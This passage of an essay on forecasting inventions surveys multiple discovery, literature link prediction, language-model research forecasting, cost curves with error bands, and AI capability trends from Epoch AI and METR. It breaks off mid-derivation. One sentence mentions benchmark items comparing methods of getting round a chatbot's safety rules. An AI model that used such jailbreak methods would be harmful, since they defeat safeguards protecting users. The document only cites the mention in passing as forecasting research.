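Coincidences on this scale would be very unlikely if nothing limited the content of inventions. Two people who each chose at random from a thousand ideas would choose the same one about one time in a thousand. Inventors evidently choose from a much shorter list, because they know the same science, use the same materials and try to meet the same needs.

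Frequent multiple discoveries don't make each invention inevitable, because they can occur even when luck plays a large part. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people reaching for a thousand apples on a tree. If each person reaches at random, nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the remaining 264. So 42% of the apples that anyone reaches for are chosen by more than one person, even though each apple had a 37% chance of being missed. Price's comparison assumes that the apples are already on the tree, so it doesn't count against the view that existing knowledge limits what people can find.

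Critics have also questioned whether the discoverers found the same thing. The historian Thomas Kuhn examined twelve people who are said to have discovered the conservation of energy in the first half of the nineteenth century. He concluded that they started with different problems and grasped different parts of the theory, and that their work looked like one discovery only after later scientists put the parts together.

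Photography shows how much a forecast's accuracy depends on how it describes the invention. Louis Daguerre and William Henry Fox Talbot both announced processes in 1839. Daguerre's produced a single picture on a silvered copper plate, while Talbot's produced a paper negative from which he could print copies. A forecaster in 1830 who predicted "a way to make a camera's image permanent" would have been right about both, but one who predicted a paper negative would have been right only about Talbot's. Cases like this are better evidence that someone will meet a need than that they will use a particular method.

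When two people find the same method at about the same time, this shows only that the method was within reach then. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers about the telephone on the same day in 1876, but that doesn't mean anyone could have described their devices in 1840. In 1875, the people best able to describe them were Bell and Gray, who were already inventing them.

### Predicting new combinations

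If the parts of an invention are usually being discussed shortly before someone combines them, a computer might be able to find them in the scientific literature. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, tried this with artificial intelligence research. They extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers published between 1992 and 2020. They built a network that links two concepts if a paper mentions both in its title or abstract. The network has about 17.9 million links out of some 2.1 billion possible.

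*Link prediction* means guessing which new lines will appear. The procedure is:

1. Take the network as it stood in an earlier year, such as 2018.
2. Choose pairs of concepts that have no line between them and give each pair a score.
3. Rank the pairs from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Check which of them had a line by 2021.

A simple way to score a pair is to add up the lines each concept already has, because concepts with many lines tend to gain more. Another is to count how many other concepts have lines to both. If no paper mentions both "speech recognition" and "tree search", but both have appeared with the same forty other concepts, someone is fairly likely to combine the two. The best methods fed many such measurements into a machine-learning program.

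Krenn and colleagues measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that gained a line above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best methods reached 0.93, and more than 0.99 for pairs that researchers later combined in at least three papers.

A method with an AUC of 0.93 can still be wrong in most of its predictions. Each test used ten million pairs, of which only about 1–3% gained a line. At 2%, that would be 200,000 pairs. To catch 80% of them, the method might also have to select about 10% of the rest. It would then make 160,000 correct predictions and 980,000 wrong ones, so only 14% would come true, though that is still seven times the rate from choosing pairs at random.

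Unlike the studies of old forecasts, this test counts omissions, because it covers pairs that a method ranked too low as well as pairs that it ranked too high. But link prediction forecasts only new pairings of existing concepts, so the test cannot count omissions that involve concepts missing from its list. Krenn and colleagues leave the prediction of new concepts as an open question. Because they took the concepts from papers published up to 2020, a test that starts from the 2016 network can include concepts that nobody had written about by then, which gives the methods some help that a real forecaster would not have.

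A correct prediction can also be uninformative. The ten concepts with the most lines include "neural network" and "deep learning", but also "real world" and "experimental result". A new line to "real world" would reveal little about what a future invention is. Krenn and colleagues accept that their method does not assess how important a new combination will be, and that a predictable combination may not be surprising. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, which uses a similar network, includes only concepts that occur at least nine times and acknowledges that this may miss promising emerging concepts.

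### Surprising combinations

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) investigated whether predictable combinations are the ones that matter. The study used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. Its model treats each paper or patent as a combination of several keywords, not just a pair. The model places keywords close together if researchers have tended to use them in related work, and it predicts that future papers will combine keywords that are close together and popular.

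Shi and Evans trained their model on data from earlier years, then gave it pairs of combinations, one from a new paper or patent and one random. It ranked the real combination higher 98% of the time in biomedicine, 97% in physics and 95% for patents. Most researchers seem to stay close to what others have recently done.

Shi and Evans then looked at the papers to which the model had given the lowest probabilities. They called a paper a "hit" if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and papers that cited the most surprising combinations of journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were highly surprising in both respects were hits. The most surprising patents were twice as likely as a random patent to be hits.

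This is some of the best evidence on what forecasters leave out. Someone who used the model to list likely research would get most ordinary papers right but tend to leave out the kind that most often proves important.

Most of the important work could still be predictable. If the most surprising group contains one paper in a hundred and half of that group's papers are hits, it accounts for only 5% of all hits. The results also don't show that a researcher should choose the strangest combination she can find, because Shi and Evans studied papers and patents and so did not see the surprising ideas that failed and went unpublished. Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance, especially for inventions.

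The sources of surprising work are partly predictable. Shi and Evans found that such work most often comes from researchers in one field who publish a solution for readers in a distant field. Papers furthest from their authors' usual subjects were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. A funding agency could use this to guess where surprises will come from without knowing what they will be.

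Some important papers are surprising in only one way. A 1990 paper by Stephen Altschul and colleagues, which introduced a program for searching protein and DNA databases, became one of the fifteen most cited papers of all time. The mix of journals it cited was more surprising than that of 97% of papers, but its keywords were more surprising than those of only 15%. A forecaster who looked only for unusual combinations of biological ideas would have missed it.

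### Asking language models which idea will work

A language model can compare whole descriptions of ideas, which contain much more information than a pair of keywords. In the easiest version of the task, the model is given two ideas and predicts which will do better. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). One pair, for example, might be two methods of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and the model had to predict which would succeed more often. Leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with the help of a program that searched for relevant papers.

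Training models specifically to compare research ideas seems to improve their forecasts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past comparisons matched or beat leading general-purpose models. The comparisons covered only language processing and came from public league tables of research results, which may contain errors. The researchers had not yet shown that such a model would help anyone choose among new ideas.

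A model that does well on these tests predicts which of two stated ideas will work. It doesn't have to generate either idea, so its success would not conflict with Popper's or MacIntyre's arguments. Such predictions could still be valuable. For example, a reliable ranking of the candidate elements might have shortened Szilard's search for one that would sustain a chain reaction.

### Asking language models for the idea itself

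In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of writing a new AI paper's title and abstract from those of the few earlier papers it relied on most. The new papers were published between October 2024 and September 2025. Another language model rated how closely the generated title and abstract matched the real ones, from 1 for unrelated work to 10 for the same contribution.

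GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and 5.86 when it could also search the earlier literature. Simply submitting one of the earlier papers, chosen at random, scored 4.31, while a random paper from the same broad field scored 1.27. Most of GPT-5's lead over an unrelated paper therefore comes from knowing which earlier work the new paper would build on, and Ajith and colleagues had supplied that information.

Some individual predictions were impressive. One of the new papers showed that a language model's internal activity contains a direction that indicates whether it can answer a question. GPT-5, given earlier papers, proposed almost the same thing and scored 9. Those papers included one on how models represent unanswerable questions and another on how they represent true and false statements as directions. Seeing how the two fitted together was an achievement, but GPT-5 did not have to pick them out of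 hundreds of thousands of papers.

Picking out the earlier papers that a future paper will build on is much harder. In a separate test, Ajith and colleagues told systems who would write a future paper and asked which earlier papers it would build on. Each system had as many guesses as there were papers to find. Only about 6–7% of the best systems' guesses were correct. A forecaster who had to choose the earlier papers before combining their ideas would therefore usually choose the wrong ones.

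Ajith and colleagues also had their systems generate a year of imaginary research, in which later papers could build on earlier imaginary ones. The imaginary papers were less varied than real papers from the same period. They also became less novel over the year, mainly because they increasingly resembled earlier imaginary papers. This suggests that such a system would be a poor way to explore what researchers might do several steps ahead, although newer models may do better.

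Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, came closer to asking models to name coming inventions. They gave each model papers on one of 52 machine learning topics, published up to a cutoff date, and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue next. Another model compared each idea with the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months and checked whether any matched both its problem and its method. They used twelve cutoff dates for each topic, for a total of 624 rounds.

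Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, had the best results. At least one of its five ideas matched a later paper in 95% of rounds, and 55% of all its ideas matched one. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 76% and 30% with the same method.

One possible reason is that Qwen's ideas were vaguer. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general each idea was on a scale from 0 to 12, without seeing the later papers. Qwen's ideas averaged 6.5 and GPT-4.1's averaged 3.6. Across the models they rated, the most general ideas matched a later paper 41% of the time and the most specific ones 21%. This fits Rescher's principle about detail and security. But Li and colleagues could not work out how much of Qwen's advantage came from vagueness and how much from better forecasting.

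People also find it hard to decide whether an idea matches a paper. When eight people tried in an earlier version of the study, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If readers can't agree whether a paper fulfils a forecast, a precise success rate has limited meaning.

The test also provides little information about what the models missed. Each round had an average of 313 later papers, and each idea could earn credit for only one of them, so even five successful ideas would account for less than 2%. Li and colleagues did not try to measure recall, because nobody can list every valid future idea in advance. Models also earned credit for predicting that researchers would continue existing work, so a high score does not require a new concept or even a new combination of old ones. Li and colleagues leave open whether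 any model precisely anticipated something novel.

CUSP, a 2026 test by Wu and colleagues, is built from about 4,700 scientific milestones. The model forecasts a milestone that the researchers have already specified, so it doesn't have to name an invention that nobody has described.

### Models that know only the past

In many of these tests, the model may already have read about the discovery it is supposed to predict. Ajith and colleagues found that this made little difference to their scores, but Li and colleagues could not rule it out. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later years.

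Researchers have therefore begun to train models only on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Its makers trained it on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from English text published before 1930, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They scanned the pages with older text-recognition software because newer AI tools can insert modern facts by mistake.

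*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test of whether language models trained only on text up to a certain date really lack later knowledge. The test measured how well the models predicted text about each of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Their errors began to rise around the date their training text ended, as one would expect if little later information had leaked in. A modern model did not show this pattern.

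This allows a fairer test of content prediction. A researcher could ask Talkie to list ways of releasing atomic energy and check whether any resembles a chain reaction. She would have to ask in the language of 1929, because a question about splitting uranium with neutrons would give away much of the answer. Some of the ideas behind a chain reaction may well be in Talkie's training text, since Rutherford had proposed in 1920 that a neutral particle might exist. She would therefore also have to count the wrong suggestions, because nobody in 1929 could have worked out what to build from one correct description among ten thousand.

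## Predicting performance without knowing the method

Forecasters who name future inventions tend to leave out many of the important ones. Predicting performance, such as how well the best battery of 2040 will perform, avoids this problem because it doesn't require naming a method. Forecasters usually make such predictions by extending a curve, and researchers have tested how well this works.

### One trend, several methods

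Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off as they approach a limit. The best available performance can still keep rising if another method takes over in time. In the invented example below, engineers measure how much energy they can store for a fixed amount of money.

| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
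| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | – | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | – | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 5 | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 | 5 | 20 | 64 | 64 |

In year 10, a forecaster notices that the best figure has doubled every five years and predicts that it will reach 64 in year 30. An expert on method A, who knows that the method can't exceed 5, might think her foolish. She turns out to be right because of method C, which nobody had thought of when she made the forecast.

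I chose numbers that made the doubling regular, but regular doubling in real technologies needs an explanation. One possible reason is that companies can profit more from finding a replacement as an old method nears its limit. Another is that many small advances average out. Suppose about 100 improvements of equal size occur independently and at random in a typical decade. The number will usually vary by about ten (the square root of 100), so progress will vary by about 10%. If the same progress comes from about four large improvements, the number will usually vary by two, or 50%. A curve is therefore a safer guide when progress comes from many small advances rather than a few large ones.

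### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

p = p₀e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost, t is the time in years, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling.

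Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936, related cost to experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

p = Bx^(−w)

B is a constant, x is the total number made so far, and w measures how fast costs fall with experience. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8, so the cost falls by about a fifth.

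*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that the two laws are not necessarily incompatible. If total production grows at a steady rate g, then x = x₀e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes

p = Bx₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with μ = −wg. The laws disagree only when production speeds up or slows down. Under Wright's law a government could make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law it can only wait. A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to predict production.

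Neither formula has a variable for inventions. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright looked only at better manufacture of a fixed design. He attributed the improvement to workers learning the job and getting better tools. That explanation gives no reason to expect the curve to continue when engineers replace the design, although later researchers have fitted the curve to technologies even where engineers had replaced the design.

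In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared how well several such laws forecast past costs. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law forecasts best, with Moore's law "not far behind". Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe the result as roughly a tie. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better, and found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between them should therefore add little to a forecaster's confidence.

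### A forecast with an error band

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong such forecasts usually are. They took y, the logarithm of a technology's cost, and assumed that it changes each year by a steady drift μ plus a random shock n:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

Statisticians call this a *random walk with drift*. If solar modules are unusually expensive this year, a forecaster who draws a fixed line through past prices expects the price to return to that line. Farmer and Lafond's forecast instead starts from this year's price, so the shock carries forward and later shocks add to it.

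To forecast the cost τ years ahead, they multiply the average yearly change by τ and add it to the latest value of y. The typical squared error is roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and no amount of past data can remove it. The τ²/m comes from estimating the drift wrongly. It grows quickly with the horizon, but a longer record makes it smaller.

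Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics, beer and DNA sequencing. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of costs up to some past date to predict costs up to twenty years later. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for a tendency of good years to follow good years. Forecasts from longer records had smaller errors, roughly as expected.

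Their forecast for solar modules shows what the method can do. A module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The record contained 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and typical shocks of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15

The simple formula gives a typical error of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or about 0.76 on the logarithmic scale. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to about 1.03. Multiplying and dividing the middle figure by e^(1.96 × 1.03), or about 7.5, gives a 95% range of 2 cents to $1.13. There is about a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013.

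For a forecast five years ahead, the factor would be about 2.5 instead of 7.5. If the record had contained five yearly changes instead of 33, the factor for 2030 would be at least 28, and the forecast would be nearly useless.

The band is wide, but it would help someone planning a power grid, and it doesn't depend on what future modules will be made of. Farmer and Lafond saw several abrupt changes of trend in their records. They didn't model these separately, but the changes made some forecasts worse and so affected the measured errors. In this sense the band allows for unforeseen methods of the kind that appeared in those 53 histories.

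This method may still be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which many people once expected to become cheap but whose cost rose by more than 10% a year on average. Even among the remaining technologies, progress at the longest horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

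### Sudden jumps

Extrapolation fails badly when a single invention moves a measure far from its earlier trend. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, about 3,400 times its own weight. The best chemical explosives were less than twice as powerful as TNT. Anyone who extrapolated the trend in explosives in 1940 would have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Soddy had written about the energy in radium decades earlier, so his readers would at least have known that such a jump was physically possible.

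AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched history for jumps like this and measured their size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the tallest building in the world is 100 metres high and the record has been rising by two metres a year. If next year's record is 320 metres instead of the expected 102, the jump equals (320 − 102)/2, or 109, years of progress.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) lists ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one interesting measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Grace (2020) reports that the investigation examined 37 trends, and counts five clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years of progress.

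The share of trends with a huge jump (10/37) is weak evidence of how often jumps happen, because AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt. Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora, and according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts (2015) warns that it did not select arbitrary trends and was not trying to estimate how often jumps happen.

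The chance of finding a jump also depends on how many measures a researcher checks. If an invention has a 5% chance of causing a jump on any one measure, a researcher who checks ten independent measures has a 40% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A forecaster who has already chosen one measure faces only the 5% chance. The study shows that enormous jumps occur, so a forecaster should not treat a smooth record as proof that none will come. But it doesn't show whether the chance of one in the next decade is 1% or 10%.

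### Reasoning models as a test

AI offers a recent test of extrapolation, because developers introduced a new paradigm while others were tracking performance closely. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first public reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train them to do this well.

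The research group Epoch AI maintains an index of AI capabilities that combines many standard tests, called benchmarks. AI models usually get close to full marks on a test within one to three years, so no single test can track progress over a long period. Epoch AI uses models that have taken several tests to put all the results on one scale. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

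Suppose a forecaster in June 2024 had known the scores of GPT-4 (125.8 in March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index had risen by 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or about 3.3 points a year. August 2025 was 1.13 years away, so her forecast would have been

130.0 + (3.3 × 1.13) ≈ 134

GPT-5 scored 16 points more. At the old rate, that score would have come almost five years later. By AI Impacts' standard, this would not count as even a moderate jump, which has to exceed ten years of progress at the old rate. The gain also came over several models instead of one.

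A trend line based on only two points is unreliable. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 114.6 to 132.7, and the forecast for August 2025 varies from 128 to 144 across that range. Other lines give better forecasts than the first one, but these are still well below GPT-5's score.

| How the forecaster draws the line | Points a year | Forecast for August 2025 | Shortfall |
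|---|---|---|---|
| Through GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 134 | 16 |
| Through the best non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 138 | 12 |
| From Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at Epoch AI's estimated rate before April 2024 | 8.3 | 139 | 11 |

Extrapolation worked better once reasoning models were public. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and its o3 scored 147.1 the following April. A line through those two points predicts 167 for June 2026, about five points more than the 162.5 scored that month by the best model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Both forecasts extrapolated nearly fourteen months ahead from two data points, but the one made before reasoning models were public had an error three times as large.

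### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

The 16 points may not be the effect of one unforeseen method. Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In that fit, the rate of progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, although the increase between those two rates is about 85%. The uncertainty is much larger than that discrepancy, since the 90% interval for the new rate runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one.

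The estimated start of the acceleration is 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released. The 90% interval for that date ends on 19 August 2024, also before the release. If the estimated date is right, reasoning models did not start the acceleration.

The date may be misleading, though, because Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet. If scores jumped in September 2024, a line that can bend but not jump would have to bend upwards earlier to get closer to the later points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement and fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. This described the data best on three of four measures, where reasoning models showed a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it covered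 only about a year of earlier models.

Separate lines describe the data well, but nobody could have used them to forecast before September 2024, because they depend on knowing which models belong to the new kind. They also can't isolate the cause, because around the same time developers began using more reinforcement learning in general and letting models use more computing power to answer each question. The three measures that sped up mostly concern mathematics and programming, which developers had prioritized and where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI also accepts that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single bend.

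Another difficulty with the test is that Epoch AI computes the scores in retrospect, partly from benchmarks that did not exist in June 2024, so a forecaster at the time could not have looked up 125.8 and 130.0. The scale also has no natural unit. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Stretching one part of the scale would turn a steady trend into an accelerating one.

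### The same test on time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures performance in a more familiar unit, time. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The tasks are mostly software and research engineering.

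METR (2026) published estimates in January 2026 based on a revised set of tasks. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the full series, which begins in 2019, and so grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Since the start of 2024 it had doubled every 88.6 days, a factor of about 17 a year.

The apparent sharp acceleration in progress depends partly on the tasks used to measure it. When METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the estimate for the full series hardly changed.

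The revision also changes how accurate a forecaster would have been. Suppose she draws a line from GPT-2, a November 2019 model with a horizon of about 0.04 minutes, to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and extends it to August 2025, when GPT-5 was released. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, unlike the two models she used to draw the line.

| Set of tasks | GPT-4, November 2023 | Forecast for August 2025 | GPT-5 as measured (95% interval) |
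|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.5 minutes | 89 minutes | 138 minutes (68–281) |
| Revised | 3.6 minutes | 26 minutes | 214 minutes (117–480) |

The forecast is somewhat low on the original tasks, though well inside the range for GPT-5, and too low by a factor of eight on the revised tasks. The models are the same in both rows, so the whole difference comes from how METR measured them. METR considers the revised tasks better overall, but it had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest and used estimates for the rest.

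*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how far the trend depends on such choices by allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although some errors could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration probably comes from the time-horizon scale.

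The easy stretch can't account for all of the faster growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes nine months later. Between the two, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, still much faster than over the full series, although both estimates are very uncertain.

### Two readings of the miss

These results may mean that the long-run trend already included gains from new methods. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, developers made models vastly larger and learned to train them on people's judgements of their answers. A line fitted to that period includes the average effect of such changes. On this reading, reasoning models were the next in a series of discoveries that the trend had always depended on. The forecast on METR's original tasks supports this interpretation.

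Alternatively, the trend may have allowed for ordinary improvements but not for one this large. Epoch AI's index supports this reading, because every line in the table falls at least 11 points short. The forecast on METR's revised tasks also supports it.

Farmer and Lafond's error band shows that the two readings are closer than they look. Across their 53 technologies, faster progress went with larger yearly shocks, according to the rough rule K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement). On METR's revised tasks, the horizon grew at a logarithmic rate of 1.12 a year from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so K would be about 0.87. With a four-year record and a forecast 1.75 years ahead, the typical error is

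0.87 × √(1.75 + 1.75²/4) ≈ 1.38

A 95% band then runs from one-fifteenth to fifteen times the forecast, or from under two minutes to about six and a half hours, which includes GPT-5's 214 minutes.

This calculation is rough because it applies a rule about costs to a different kind of measure, and this horizon grew faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. But it suggests that a forecaster with a realistic idea of how erratically technology improves would not have been astonished by GPT-5, even on the measure where her central forecast did worst. Her mistake would have been to rely on that forecast without the range around it. Still, a range from two minutes to six and a half hours would have been little help to anyone deciding how to prepare.

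I therefore think the second reading is right when the trend is short and the band is narrow, which is how people often use these charts. The first is defensible only when the record is long and the band is very wide. Estimating how often new paradigms exceed the band requires a record of several, not just one.

### Newer figures

In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, scores rose steadily by 14 points a year among the best reasoning models, compared with 6 among non-reasoning ones. If this trend continues, the best score on 1 January 2027 will be about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

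That interval assumes the best models will stay scattered around a straight line. It allows for uncertainty about the slope, but not for another change in it. Epoch AI's interval around the non-reasoning line ended in February 2025, when it ran from 130 to 140. Extending it to August would add about three points, which would still leave GPT-5's score of 150 well above it.

The slope may have changed again, at least inside one company. METR spent eleven weeks examining the AI developer Anthropic and published a report on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

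METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR ruled out more computing power as the source. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they could not explain why it lasted.

If METR is right, this problem for extrapolation differs from the one that reasoning models posed. Farmer and Lafond's model assumes that the drift stays the same however good the technology becomes. Unlike solar cells, AI models may help to design their successors, so the drift could rise with performance. A forecast could then be too low even if nobody discovered a new paradigm.

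The public evidence for this is limited. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the acceleration but concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single step up and no lasting change of pace. The evidence against that view comes from Anthropic's unreleased models.

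In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy, computer-marked tasks, and that AI does much worse on the messy work inside companies. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Both trends can be correct because they are based on different kinds of work. A company that wants to predict when it can hand over its own research to AI would do better to extrapolate from AI's performance on that research, even with only a few months of data and a much wider range of uncertainty.

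## AI timelines that wait on an undiscovered method

Anyone who extrapolates AI's progress assumes that something will sustain it. Many sceptics doubt that large language models (LLMs) can sustain it all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They think AGI needs a paradigm that nobody has found. Some conclude that AGI must be far off, and others that nobody can predict when it will arrive.

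### The case for a missing method

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn to predict text instead of building a model of the physical world. *A Bear Case*, an online essay from 2025, predicts that no known way of improving AI will be enough for AGI, and admits "I don't know the timings". According to an article that Slashdot reposted in May 2025, an AI developer called Frosst and other sceptics think human-level AI needs at least one big idea that nobody has yet had. The article says there is no way of knowing how long that idea will take to arrive.

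If nobody can know how long it will take to discover the missing method, nobody can know that it will take decades. Physicists had a working reactor nine years after Rutherford's 1933 "moonshine" speech, from which listeners could have concluded that atomic power was decades away.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the sceptics' premise but finds it alarming. He argued in 2025 that LLMs will never be able to found and run a large company without human help, and that a different kind of algorithm will. He points to the human brain, whose design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, most of which serve other purposes. That design has hardly changed since people lived on the savannah, yet it enabled them to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple learning algorithm exists that researchers have not yet found.

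Like radium in Soddy's argument, the brain shows that the function is physically possible, but not how or when people will achieve it. The sun likewise shows that fusion can release energy, but engineers still have no commercial fusion plant.

Byrnes guesses that the new method would need about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Once the method did anything impressive, he thinks developers would need at most about two years and thirty person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. He says nobody knows when the method will arrive, but his usual estimate is "probably 5 to 25 years". He notes that LLMs went from not existing to GPT-4 in five years, and that deep learning was still a minor research area in 2012.

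His figures are guesses, and several people who replied to him doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple. But his range shows that someone can expect an undiscovered paradigm and still give a useful arrival prediction without naming a date. David Deutsch would reject even that range, for the same reasons he rejects all probabilities of this kind.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander took on the sceptics in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will fall short, and asks how long a replacement would take. He lists these landmarks on the way to modern LLMs:

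- neural networks, in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers, in 1967
- modern deep learning, in 2010
- the transformer, the design behind LLMs, in 2017
- chatbots trained on people's judgements of their answers, in 2022
- models that reason at length before answering, in 2024

Alexander compares the list to an evolutionary tree. AGI and today's LLMs may share a recent ancestor or a distant one, and its date suggests how long the detour will be. LeCun, as Alexander describes him, accepts deep learning and objects only to LLMs, so on his view the detour starts in 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants to combine deep learning with something else, would date its start earlier.

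Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will last about as long again. LLMs are nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in nine years. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so he expects an advance as large as deep learning in sixteen. He gives a 25% chance that the first comes within three years and a 25% chance that the second comes within five.

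He does not give a formula, but his numbers fit a simple one. Suppose the last advance came T years ago, and the forecaster is at a random point in the gap before the next. The fraction of the gap that has passed, f, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the whole gap lasts T/f years. The next advance comes within t years if T/f is no more than T + t, which means that f is at least T/(T + t). The chance of this is

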